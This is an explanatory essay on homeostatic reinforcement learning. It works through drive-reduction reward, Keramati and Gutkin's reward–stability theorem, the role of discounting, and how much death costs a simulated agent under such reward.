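# Does homeostatic drive-reduction reward make survival a terminal or an instrumental value?

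## What is drive-reduction reward, and what would it mean to value survival for itself?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is both a theory of motivation and a method for training artificial agents. An animal or a robot earns reward when some quantity in its body, such as blood sugar, temperature or battery charge, moves closer to its ideal level. Homeostasis means keeping such quantities within narrow bounds, and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two in a form that later work has largely kept. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that collects as much of this reward as it can keeps its body stable.

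Stable bodies tend to stay alive, so the theory can naturally be read as explaining why animals try to survive. It is less clear whether an agent with this kind of reward would value survival for itself or only for something that survival makes possible. Telling these apart takes a few concepts from reinforcement learning and a distinction from philosophy.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Suppose a simulated animal has one internal variable, energy, which runs from 0 to 100 and is ideally 50. The animal burns one unit at each step when it doesn't eat, gains 30 units from a meal, and dies if its energy reaches 0 or 100. The upper limit is a bit artificial, but simulations use such limits. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged simulated animal with two nutrient levels, each with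 an ideal value of 0. The animal dies if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1. An agent's viability zone is the set of internal states in which it is alive.

An agent interacts with an environment, which is everything outside the agent's control that responds to its actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes a policy as the rule that picks an action given the agent's current state, and the reward function as the measure of how good an action is in that state. A crude policy for the example animal would be to walk towards food whenever energy is below 40 and rest otherwise.

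The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 now, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. A state can therefore have a high value even if it brings no reward itself. For example, a hungry animal that can see food is in a better position than one that cannot, although neither has eaten yet.

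Many tasks come in episodes, which have a beginning and an end. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that always produces a reward of zero. Death fits this description if it means an irreversible end to the agent's interaction with its environment, after which the agent neither acts nor receives reward, as it does here. Whether reaching such an end is bad for the agent depends on the rewards along the way. In one of their examples, the episode ends when the agent fails, so the agent does best by delaying the end as long as possible. In another, the agent has to reach the top of a hill quickly and does best by ending the episode as soon as it can.

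### From Hull's drive to a reward formula

In standard reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the rewards, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out. An animal has no designer, so its rewards must come from somewhere else. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives them from drive reduction, an older idea from psychology.

Drive-reduction theory comes from the Yale psychologist Clark Hull. In his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*, a need is a shortage or an excess in the conditions, such as food and water, that an organism requires for survival. Needs give rise to drives, such as hunger, which energize behavior, and an action that occurs just before a need diminishes becomes more likely. Hull was not consistent about what has to diminish. Gondra's *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull* (2006) shows that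 the book alternates between the need itself and the stimulus that accompanies the drive, such as hunger pangs. One difficulty with choosing the need was that eating does not remove the need for food at once, because digestion takes time. By 1949, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull held that a response is strengthened by a drop in the receptor activity characteristic of a need. This change matters for survival. If relieving a need were what strengthened a response, an animal would learn to do what keeps it alive. Under the 1949 law it learns to do whatever reduces the signal, which may or may not keep it alive, depending on how well the signal tracks the need.

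Drive theories dominated thinking about motivation until the 1970s. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) recounts that psychologists usually thought of a drive as an unpleasant state and of reward as its removal, and that experiments with electrical brain stimulation then did much to turn the field towards theories in which rewards attract. Keramati and Gutkin accept several other criticisms of Hull. Food injected into a vein does not reward an animal, even though it reduces the need. Animals also prepare for disturbances before any deficit exists, and they work for signals that reduce no drive, such as a light that predicts food. (Hull did have a corollary that a neutral stimulus becomes reinforcing itself if it regularly accompanies reinforcement.) Keramati and Gutkin respond by making drive reduction the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm, which can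 then carry value back from the meal to whatever predicts it.

For this they need a formula. The setpoint is the ideal value of an internal variable, or of all of them together. The drive, D, is a number that is zero at the setpoint and positive everywhere else, and it measures how far the internal state is from the setpoint. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the current levels of the internal variables, and s₁, s₂ and so on are their setpoints, then:

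D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters that control the shape of the drive. With m = n = 2, the formula gives Euclidean distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin note. The 2014 paper mistakenly says that m = n = 1 does this, but that choice adds up the separate deviations. The mistake doesn't matter for an agent with a single variable, because both choices then give the difference between the setpoint and the current level.

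Drive-reduction reward is then the drive before a step minus the drive after it:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The table shows how much the same meal is worth to the example animal at four energy levels. The third column uses the plain difference as the drive. The last column uses the square of that difference, which the formula gives for one variable when n is twice m.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Reward, plain drive | Reward, squared drive |
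|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | +30 | +1,500 |
| 20 | 50 | +30 | +900 |
| 35 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | −30 | −900 |

A meal that rewards a hungry animal punishes a full one, because it pushes energy past the setpoint. At an energy level of 35, the meal is worth nothing, since the animal ends up as far above the setpoint as it was below. Unlike the plain drive, the squared drive also makes the meal more valuable the hungrier the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with n > m > 1 partly to capture this effect, since rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it.

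Their choice of exponents also makes one need reduce the reward for meeting another, and so does Euclidean distance. Suppose the animal has a water variable too, and drive is the Euclidean distance from the setpoint. If energy is 30 units short and water is at its setpoint, the drive is 30, and a meal that removes the energy deficit brings a reward of 30. If water is also 40 units short, the drive starts at 50 and the same meal lowers it to 40, for a reward of 10. The meal restores just as much energy but earns a third of the reward, because thirst accounted for most of the distance before the animal ate.

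Suppose the animal has an energy of 20, food is two steps away, and the reward is based on the plain drive. Each step takes the animal one unit further from the setpoint, for a reward of −1, and the meal then brings +30. With γ at 0.9, the return over these three steps is −1 − 0.9 + 24.3, or 22.4, so the animal accepts two small punishments because they lead to the meal.

Unlike the drive in the modern formula, Hull's hunger drive rises for about 59 hours without food and then declines. Hull's drive measured how strongly an animal is moved to act, so he multiplied it by a factor for the weakness that comes with starvation. If one used that curve to calculate drive-reduction reward, an animal would earn reward by starving past the peak. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin rule this out by requiring the drive to increase steadily with distance from the setpoint.

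Another way to turn a drive into a reward is to penalize the agent for its current drive. This reward, called the drive cost, is −D at every step. It is the natural choice in control theory, where the problem is to minimize a cost over time. The two rewards can be very different at a given moment. If something held the example animal's energy at 20, its drive-reduction reward at every step would be zero, because its drive would not change, while its drive cost would be −30.

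Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) note in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* that some designers of emotional robots define an agent's well-being as a constant minus the drive. The change in well-being from one step to the next equals the drive-reduction reward, because the constant cancels out. If the agent instead received well-being itself as reward, the constant would remain, and a positive constant would add a fixed reward for every step the agent is alive, which drive-reduction reward does not include.

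### What it could mean to value survival

Philosophers distinguish between things we value for their own sake, which have terminal value, and things we value because of what they lead to, which have instrumental value. If you want a friend to be happy, and not because of anything you would get out of it, your friend's happiness is a terminal value for you. A bus ticket has instrumental value because you want it to get across town. If someone offers you a lift, you lose nothing by throwing the ticket away.

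Some cases fit neither description well. A pianist who wants to perform a whole sonata has to play the slow movement, which is part of the performance rather than a cause of it, as practice is. Something valued as part of an end is a constitutive means to that end. Nothing here corresponds to the offer of a lift, because a performance without the slow movement would be incomplete.

Survival could have any of these kinds of value. One person may want to go on living for its own sake. Another may want to live long enough to finish a book, and would mind dying much less if they trusted a colleague to finish it just as well. For a person who wants a long, healthy life, being alive next year is arguably part of the goal rather than a means to it.

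In reinforcement learning, terminal value most obviously corresponds to whatever the reward function scores, and instrumental value to the high value of a state that brings no reward itself but leads to reward later. These parallels are useful but can mislead, because "the agent values survival" might be a claim about the purposes behind the agent, about its reward function, or about what the agent pursues once it has learned.

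The purposes behind an agent belong to its designer or, loosely speaking, to evolution. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin write that the primary goal of all living beings is to survive and maintain fitness. Keramati and Gutkin also begin with what survival requires, but they later concede that, from an evolutionary perspective, stability and survival may themselves be means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves. For the builder of a robot, survival is often plainly instrumental, since a cleaning robot, for example, must survive to keep cleaning.

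As its formula shows, drive-reduction reward depends only on the distance from the setpoint before and after a step. It can promote survival very well without including survival as a quantity, just as a thermostat can protect a house's pipes from freezing while measuring only the temperature of the hallway.

The reward function alone doesn't determine what the trained agent pursues. Suppose a lamp hung above the feeder throughout the example animal's training. The animal may have learned to go where food is or to go to the lamp, and its behavior during training would be the same either way. In a new place where the lamp and the feeder are far apart, an animal that had learned to go to the lamp could starve underneath it, even though its reward function hadn't changed.

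Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories, and animals seek it out anyway. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that the brain cannot wait for digestion, so it estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce the drive. For saccharin the estimate is too high. On this account, evolution favored animals that got enough energy, the reward tracks the energy a food seems to contain, and the animal seeks sweet things. These three differ for saccharin, but they usually coincide, so an observer who saw the animal eating ripe fruit could not tell which of them explained its behavior. Keramati and Gutkin add that their stability result holds only as long as the estimates are right on average.

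Survival arguably enters the reward indirectly, through the choice of setpoints. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses the same reward up to a constant factor, treats the internal variables and their setpoints as fundamental to the agent's viability rather than arbitrary. This is a reasonable thing to require of a designer, but it does not put death into the formula. With the plain drive, the example animal receives a penalty of 1 when its energy falls from 50 to 49, and the same penalty when its energy falls from 1 to 0, which kills it. The squared drive raises the penalty for the fatal step to 99, but the penalty for the step before it is already 97, so there is no jump at the edge of the viability zone. The reward in Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues' simulation also has no separate term for dying. It combines drive reduction with small penalties for posture and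 effort.

This is the puzzle. The reward formula never mentions death, yet its proponents present the theory as an account of how organisms survive.

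## What does the equivalence between reward and stability prove?

Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximizing discounted drive-reduction reward also keeps the internal state as close to the setpoint as possible, which connects the reward formula to staying alive. They first stated the result in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), where they concluded that collecting reward is just a means to the more basic objective of homeostasis. Their 2014 paper gives the proof, which is only a few lines of algebra.

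### The proof

Suppose an agent's drive starts at D₀ and then takes the values D₁, D₂ and so on, until after k steps the agent is at the setpoint and its drive is zero. Keramati and Gutkin compare two totals for this path. One is the sum of discounted rewards, R:

R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … + γᵏ⁻¹(Dₖ₋₁ − Dₖ)

The other is the sum of discounted drives, S, which measures how far the agent strays from the setpoint along the way:

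S = D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ

Each drive between D₀ and Dₖ appears twice in R. D₁, for example, has a minus sign in the first bracket and a plus sign in the next one, where γ multiplies it. Together these come to −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ contributes −γ(1 − γ)D₂, and so on along the path. Only D₀ has no partner to cancel against, and Dₖ is zero. Therefore:

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)S

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting point, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is less than 1. So the path with the largest R also has the smallest S.

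The table applies this to three paths that begin with a drive of 4 and are at the setpoint after three steps.

| Path of drives | Rewards | S, with γ = 0.9 | R, with γ = 0.9 | R, with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 4.8 | 3.52 | 4 |
| 4, 0, 6, 0 | 4, −6, 6 | 5.4 | 3.46 | 4 |

For the path 4, 2, 0, 0, the discounted rewards add up to 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. The formula also gives 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. With γ at 0.9, ranking paths by return gives the same order as ranking them by stability.

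The algebra uses only one fact about the drive D, that it equals zero where the path ends. It would work just as well if D were the distance from the town hall. An agent that earned reward for each step toward the town hall and lost reward for each step away would do best by staying near it. Any connection with survival therefore has to come from the choice of drive, in particular from whether the drive rises with the risk of dying.

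One reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper raised a related objection, in comments that eLife published with the paper. Keramati and Gutkin claimed to prove that seeking reward is equivalent to physiological stability, but the reviewer thought they had assumed this when they defined the drive as distance from the setpoint. They responded by adding the words "Within this framework" to the claim in the abstract. Another reviewer found it "a little self-evident" that methods for optimal control apply to homeostasis, and thought the harder problem was to explain why homeostasis should give rise to optimal control.

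The theorem does show that an animal at its setpoint can't gain by starving itself first, even though a meal is more rewarding to a hungry animal. Suppose the animal lets its drive rise from zero to 10 and then eats until the drive is zero again. It loses 10 and then gains 10, but the gain comes a step later and counts for only 9 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. The animal would have done better to stay at its setpoint. The theorem shows that the same is true of every pattern of fasting and feasting that ends at the setpoint.

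The equivalence between reward and stability holds only if the reward is drive reduction and nothing else. Keramati and Gutkin simulated overeating by giving very tasty food a fixed bonus on top of drive reduction, and the agent's internal state settled above the setpoint. With a squared drive, adding a bonus of T to food that raises the internal variable by K changes the food's value as much as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). If every meal brought the example animal a bonus of 600, each would be worth as much as if the animal's ideal energy level were 60 instead of 50. The animal would still be maximizing its reward, but it would no longer be keeping its energy as close as possible to 50.

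### Why the agent has to discount

If γ is 1, 1 − γ is zero and S drops out of the formula. Every path that ends at the setpoint then earns D₀, however far the agent strays on the way, as the last column of the table shows.

Suppose the example animal's energy is 20 and there is food in front of it. If it eats at once, its energy rises to 50 and it earns a reward of 30. It could instead fast for 19 steps, until its energy is down to 1, then eat two meals, which take it to 61, and rest for 11 steps until its energy falls to 50. Without discounting, this longer route also earns 30. With γ at 0.9, eating at once still earns 30, but the longer route earns about −2.9. This is why Keramati and Gutkin write that an undiscounted agent can be indifferent between the shortest path to the setpoint and one that "threatens survival".

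The paper illustrates the argument with an hour's walk in the hills, from a drop-off point to a pickup point, in which height stands for drive. A walker who wants to keep low, and who cares more about the near future, should go down at once and spend as long as possible at the bottom. The paper then says, wrongly, that if all moments count equally, the walker's summed height depends only on the two end points. The summed descents minus the summed climbs depend only on the end points, but the summed height also depends on the route. In the table, the drives after the start add up to 2 for the path 4, 2, 0, 0 and to 5 for the path 4, 3, 2, 0. An agent penalized for its drive at every step would prefer the first path even without discounting.

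So drive-reduction reward needs discounting to favor stability, though stability itself doesn't require it. This may be what troubled a reviewer who objected that, in standard reinforcement learning, a policy's value depends on the whole path and not just on where it starts and finishes. The reviewer was right about most rewards, including the drive cost, but drive-reduction reward is an exception because everything between the end points cancels.

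Another reviewer's objection also weakens the case that the theorem explains why animals discount. The reviewer thought it much more plausible that animals discount because the future is hard to predict. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew their claim that theirs was the only possible normative explanation of discounting, but kept the mathematical point.

In a gentler example from Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper, an animal receives a signal that its temperature will soon drop by a certain amount and then return to normal. The animal can shiver beforehand to warm itself up. Suppose the drop is 4 degrees, the drive is squared and γ is 0.9. The animal's return is −1.44 if it doesn't shiver, −0.76 if it warms itself by 2 degrees and −1.6 if it warms itself by 4. When γ is just below 1, the best amount of warming is close to half the expected drop. If γ is exactly 1, the return is zero however much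 the animal shivers, so it has no reason to prepare.

Reward shaping also shows why discounting matters. It means giving an agent extra rewards, usually to help it learn faster, but the agent may chase these rewards and neglect its task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential. The extra reward for a step is the discount factor γ times the potential after the step, minus the potential before it.

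If the potential is minus the drive, this extra reward is D(before) − γD(after). Drive-reduction reward can then be split in two:

D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets is pure shaping, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is a drive penalty, scaled down by 1 − γ and applied to the state the agent arrives in. Yoshida and colleagues mention that work from 2024 had already related homeostatic reward to shaping. A hungry animal gets a large reward for eating, but the course of life with the higher return is the one with less drive, not the one with more relief from hunger. If γ is 1, the drive penalty vanishes and only shaping is left, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of these courses.

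Discounting also determines what counts as stable. The path 4, 0, 6, 0 goes further from the setpoint than the other two and comes last in the table. But if γ is 0.5, its sum of discounted drives is 3, while the sum for 4, 3, 2, 0 is 4. The agent then prefers the path with the large deviation, because the deviation comes later. Keramati and Gutkin predict similar behavior in animals. If an animal is going to get both an outcome that brings it closer to the setpoint and one that takes it further away, it should take the helpful one first. If γ is 0, the theorem remains true, but stability then means only a low drive after the next step. A very impatient agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while heading for a dangerous state a few steps later.

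### Which lives the theorem covers

Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that end at the setpoint, and Yoshida and colleagues kept this condition when they restated the theorem in 2025. An animal that starves to death does not end at its setpoint, so the theorem does not rank a path that ends in death against one that ends at the setpoint.

If the final drive is not zero, the algebra leaves an extra term, −γᵏDₖ, and maximizing reward may no longer be the same as minimizing the sum of drives. Reward shaping has the same problem. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that shaping can change the best policy when episodes end in states with arbitrary potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode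 can end. The setpoint meets this requirement because the drive there is zero, but a state of starvation does not.

The condition also fits poorly with animals that stay alive. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the original model the internal state stays fixed when the agent does nothing. The agent can therefore reach its setpoint once and then stop acting forever. A real animal keeps using energy. The example animal can reach an energy level of 50 but can't stay there, so the proof as written doesn't apply to it.

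The proof also applies to a life that never ends. After k steps, the leftover term is γᵏDₖ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows if the drive has a maximum. The example animal's plain drive never exceeds 50, so with γ at 0.9 the term is at most about 0.001 after 100 steps. *Calculus on MDPs* uses the same argument to show that the end term in shaping disappears. The formula R = D₀ − (1 − γ)S therefore holds for an endless life whether or not the agent ever reaches its setpoint.

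For such a life, (1 − γ)S has a simple interpretation. The weights on the successive drives are 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, and they add up to one. So (1 − γ)S is a weighted average of all the drives to come, in which the nearest ones count most. If we call it the average future drive, then:

return = current drive − average future drive

An animal with a current drive of 30 and an average future drive of 5 has a return of 25. It can't change the 30, so it maximizes its return by making its average future drive as low as possible.

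The equivalence changes little when the future is uncertain. The formula holds for each possible future, so it also holds for their probability-weighted average. An agent that maximizes its expected return therefore minimizes the expected value of its average future drive. An extreme state counts in proportion to its probability and its drive, so at any given future step, a 1 in 40 chance of a drive of 40 counts exactly as much as a certain drive of 1.

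### The theorem in continuous time

Laurencon and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent acts in separate steps. In their model the internal state changes all the time, whether or not the agent does anything, and the reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. They write V for the discounted integral of this reward and J for the discounted integral of the drive itself. Integration by parts then gives:

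V = D(now) + ln(γ) · J

The logarithm of γ is negative when γ is between 0 and 1, so a larger V again means a smaller J. For γ = 0.9 the logarithm is about −0.105, which replaces the −0.1 in the version with steps.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, repeat this result and criticize the earlier framework for treating homeostasis as an episode rather than a continuous goal. In both versions, the agent learns an estimate of J, not the value of drive-reduction reward, and chooses actions that keep J low. The theorem justifies this substitution because the two objectives favor the same policies, and the substitution means the algorithm doesn't have to compute a derivative.

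But the substitution relies on the agent never dying. Both papers describe J as the discounted drive over the agent's remaining lifetime, yet the integral runs to infinity. They mention death only to explain why the internal variables have limits, since the body will either correct an extreme value or die from it. In the 2024 simulation, the agent's internal resource levels fell below zero early in training. The paper calls this a "shock state", but the agent kept exploring and eventually learned where to find what it needed.

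### Avoiding extremes is not avoiding death

One reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's paper objected that the argument for discounting seemed to require an animal that could raise its body temperature to 45°C and then bring it back to 37°C. An animal that reached 45°C would never come back, so the reviewer thought the argument solved a problem that existed only in the formalism. In response, Keramati and Gutkin added a section, "Stepping back from the brink", in which they tried to show that their agents would learn to avoid such states without having to visit them.

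In the simulation, Keramati and Gutkin gave the agent one internal variable with a setpoint of 0. On each trial the agent could raise or lower the variable by one unit. The variable started at 30, and the agent had no information about the effects of its actions, so at first it moved at random. An agent that moves at random will probably turn back before it gets very far. The chance of taking ten steps in a row away from the setpoint is 1 in 1,024. Each move away brought a punishment, which made the agent less likely to repeat that move from the same place.

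In a million trials, the agent never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. In another simulation, 100,000 agents ran for 1,500 trials each. Their average position converged on the setpoint, and the largest deviation by any agent was 61.

These are good results for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but no state in the simulation was lethal. The agent at 61 could move back. The example animal dies when it is 50 units from its setpoint, and if the same limit had applied here, at least one of the 100,000 agents would have died with no chance to learn from the experience. The simulation shows that agents learn to avoid extremes when they are free to move in either direction. It doesn't address the reviewer's central point that some states allow no return.

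The simulation result doesn't depend on the theorem either. Keramati and Gutkin report that agents also avoided extremes when γ was 0 and when it was 1. According to the theorem, an agent with γ at 1 should have no preference for staying near the setpoint if it eventually returns there. The simulated agent probably avoided extremes anyway because it gives unfamiliar states a value of zero. When it considers moving further out than it has ever been, it has learned about the punishment for moving away but not about the reward it could earn by coming back.

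Keramati and Gutkin also connect survival with risk aversion. They simulated an agent choosing between two compartments that provided the same average amount of energy but with different degrees of risk, and it learned to prefer the safer one. They suggest that organisms avoid the risky option in such cases because a severe disturbance, even an unlikely one, might be life-threatening.

In the model, though, risk aversion comes from the shape of the drive. Suppose the example animal has an energy of 20 and can choose between 15 units of food for certain and a coin toss for 30 units or nothing. With the plain drive, both options have an expected reward of 15. With the squared drive, the certain food gives a reward of 675 and the coin toss gives an expected reward of 450, so the animal prefers the certain food. These figures would be the same if the animal died at an energy level of 19 instead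 of 0.

Risk aversion can even work against survival. Suppose the animal's energy is 5 and its next proper meal is six steps away. It can have 1 unit of food now, or toss a coin for 2 units or nothing. If it takes the certain unit, its energy will reach 0 on the sixth step and it will die. If it tosses the coin, it has an even chance of reaching the meal with 1 unit of energy left. With the squared drive, the immediate reward is 89 for the certain unit and 88 on average for the coin toss, so an animal that considered only this reward would take the certain unit and die. An animal that looked further ahead might well toss the coin, but it would do so because of the reward it expects from the later meal.

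## What does death cost an agent that receives only drive-reduction reward?

Keramati and Gutkin proved their theorem only for lives that end at the setpoint, but their algebra extends easily to deaths elsewhere. How much reward an agent loses by dying depends on its drive at that moment. A starving agent can lose a great deal, while a comfortable agent can often end up with more reward by dying than by living on.

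### The return of a life that ends in death

Suppose an agent starts with a drive of D₀ and dies on step k with a drive of Dₖ. It gets the usual drive-reduction reward for the fatal step and nothing afterwards, so its return is:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … + γᵏ⁻¹(Dₖ₋₁ − Dₖ)

The drives from D₁ to Dₖ₋₁ partly cancel as in the original proof, and each leaves −(1 − γ) times its discounted value. The last drive, Dₖ, appears only once, because the agent doesn't live to take another step from there. Collecting the terms gives:

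return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵏ⁻²Dₖ₋₁) − γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ

If the agent dies at its setpoint, the last drive, Dₖ, is zero and the result is Keramati and Gutkin's formula. Otherwise, Dₖ has much more weight than the earlier drives because it isn't multiplied by 1 − γ.

To see what the last term means, imagine an agent that has the same drives up to step k but doesn't die. Instead its drive gets stuck at Dₖ for ever. In an endless life, step k lowers the return by (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ, the next step lowers it by γ times as much, and so on. The total from step k onwards is:

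(1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ × 1/(1 − γ) = γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ

This equals the last term in the return of the agent that died. So with drive-reduction reward, dying is worth the same as living forever with the drive frozen at its last value. In both cases, the agent receives zero reward at every step.

For example, suppose an agent's drive goes from 4 to 2 to 3, and then the agent dies. Its rewards are 2 and −1, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. The formula gives the same result: 4 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.1. If γ were 1, the return would be D₀ − Dₖ, so for a given starting drive it would depend on the agent's drive at death but not on when it died.

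### When living is better than dying

Some deaths leave the drive unchanged. For example, a well-fed animal that dies in a fall is still well fed. If such a death happens on the next step, the reward and the return are both zero. The return from living on is the current drive minus the average future drive, so living on is better than such a death only if the current drive is higher than the average future drive.

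Suppose the average future drive is 2. An agent with a drive of 5 gains 3 in reward by living on, while an agent at its setpoint, where the drive is 0, loses 2 by living on.

If the agent with a drive of 5 died, it would miss out on a return of 3, so the common explanation that agents have reason to avoid death because it ends their rewards is right in its case. The explanation fails for the agent at its setpoint, because its remaining rewards add up to −2. That agent may have many good meals ahead of it, but their rewards only make up, late, for what it lost by getting hungry.

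The example animal shows how often this happens even in a good life. Suppose it always has food within reach. It keeps its plain drive as low as possible, never above 15, by letting its energy fall to 35, eating to raise it to 65, and repeating the cycle. The table gives the animal's prospects at five points in this cycle, with γ at 0.9.

| Energy | Current drive | Average future drive | Return from living on |
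|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 15 | 8.4 | +6.6 |
| 55 | 5 | 4.9 | +0.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| 45 | 5 | 9.5 | −4.5 |
| 35 | 15 | 9.1 | +5.9 |

At any energy from 40 to 54, the animal would get a higher return by dying than by continuing this life. This depends on where its energy is heading as well as on its current drive. The drive is 5 at both 55 and 45, but at 55 the animal is about to pass through its setpoint, while at 45 it is getting hungrier. If γ is very close to 1, the direction hardly matters, and the average future drive is close to 7.7, the plain average over the cycle.

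An agent that prefers living to dying immediately may still prefer to die a little later. In the earlier example, an animal with an energy of 20 had to walk two steps to a meal, and its return over the walk and the meal was 22.4. If it died right after eating, that would be its total return. If it stayed by the feeder and kept to the cycle above, its total would be about 18.1, so its best plan is to eat and then find a way to die.

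More generally, the return can't exceed the current drive, because the average future drive can't be negative. The return reaches this maximum only if the drive falls to zero on the next step and stays there. A living animal's drive can't stay at zero because the animal burns energy, but its drive can stay at zero after death if it dies at the setpoint.

While the needy agent has an interest in survival, that interest is also limited, because the agent will risk death to eat sooner. Suppose the animal's energy is 20 and two paths lead to plentiful food. The long path takes five steps. The short path takes one step but runs along a cliff, where the animal may fall to its death. With γ at 0.9, the short path has the higher expected return if the chance of falling is below about 44%. With γ at 0.99, the limit is about 5%, because four more steps of hunger matter less relative to the rest of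 the animal's life.

### Starving and falling

Starvation differs from other deaths because the animal dies when its drive is high. Suppose the animal has an energy of 1 and a meal in front of it. If it eats now and keeps eating sensibly, its return is about 41. If it doesn't eat, its energy falls to 0 and it dies with a return of −1. The penalty for the fatal step is tiny, but the animal also misses all the relief it could have had, so starving lowers its return by about 42.

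An animal that falls to its death from a cliff when its energy is 50 gets a return of zero, compared with −6.7 if it lives on. Death therefore brings no penalty and raises the animal's return by 6.7.

Starvation also lowers the return less when it is further in the future. If an animal at its setpoint never eats again, it dies after 50 steps. With γ at 0.9, its return is about −9.9, only 3.2 worse than with regular meals. Nearly all of this comes from the growing hunger before death. The drive of 50, frozen at death, contributes less than 0.3 because it is 50 steps away. An animal that discounts the future this heavily has little reason to worry about starving while it is full, although it has a strong reason to eat once it is hungry.

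In the example as it stands, the animal dies only if its energy reaches 0 or 100. At both limits its drive is at its maximum of 50. No life can have an average future drive above 50, so the animal can never gain by dying at a limit. An agent with drive-reduction reward will therefore avoid death in this world even without a penalty for dying, and an observer could easily conclude that it wants to live. To test that conclusion, the observer would have to add a hazard that kills the animal without raising its drive.

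The limits of the viability zone protect the agent in the example because they are as far as possible from the setpoint, but closer limits may not. Suppose the animal died when its energy reached 55 instead of 100. At an energy of 25, it could eat at once, which would take it to 55 and kill it with a drive of 5. Or it could wait a step, eat safely at 24, and survive, letting its energy fall to 24 again before each later meal. With γ at 0.9, the fatal meal gives a return of 20 and the safe life gives about 17.3, so the animal does better by eating the fatal meal.

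An agent loses more reward from a hazard that changes something its drive measures. If the animal had an internal variable for bodily damage, a fall would raise its drive before killing it, and the animal would have a reason to keep away from cliffs. The strength of that reason would depend on how much the damage raised the drive, not on the fall being fatal.

### What the program does when the agent dies

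These results apply when the program rewards the agent for its actual change in drive on the fatal step and then stops. A program can handle death in other ways, and this choice can matter more than the shape of the drive.

One alternative is to assign the dead state a drive of zero. This could easily happen by accident, such as when a program stores internal variables as deviations from the setpoint and fills in zeros when the agent dies. The fatal step then brings a reward equal to the agent's whole current drive, D₀, as if death had met all its needs. This reward is largest for a starving agent. Dying at once returns D₀, while living on returns D₀ minus the average future drive. Death is therefore better at every level of drive, unless the agent can reach its setpoint at once and stay there.

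Alternatively, the program may start a new episode after the agent dies, and the learning algorithm may treat the new episode as a continuation of the old one. Many algorithms estimate the value of a step by adding its reward to the discounted value of the next state. If the program doesn't mark the death as an end, the next state is the first state of the new episode, so the estimated value of dying includes the discounted value of starting again.

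The table compares these treatments for the example animal, with food always within reach and γ at 0.9. In the last column, each new episode starts at an energy of 50, the reward includes the jump in drive, and the animal lives normally afterwards.

| Energy | Living on | Dying, drive frozen | Dying, drive set to zero | Dying, then restarting at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23.9 | 0 | 30 | 23.9 |
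| 45 | −4.5 | 0 | 5 | −1.1 |
| 50 | −6.7 | 0 | 0 | −6.1 |

With the restart, dying at an energy of 20 is worth as much as eating, since both take the animal to 50. At 50, dying is slightly better than living, because the restart saves the animal a step of getting hungrier. If the animal could die at every step, it could keep its energy at 50 forever.

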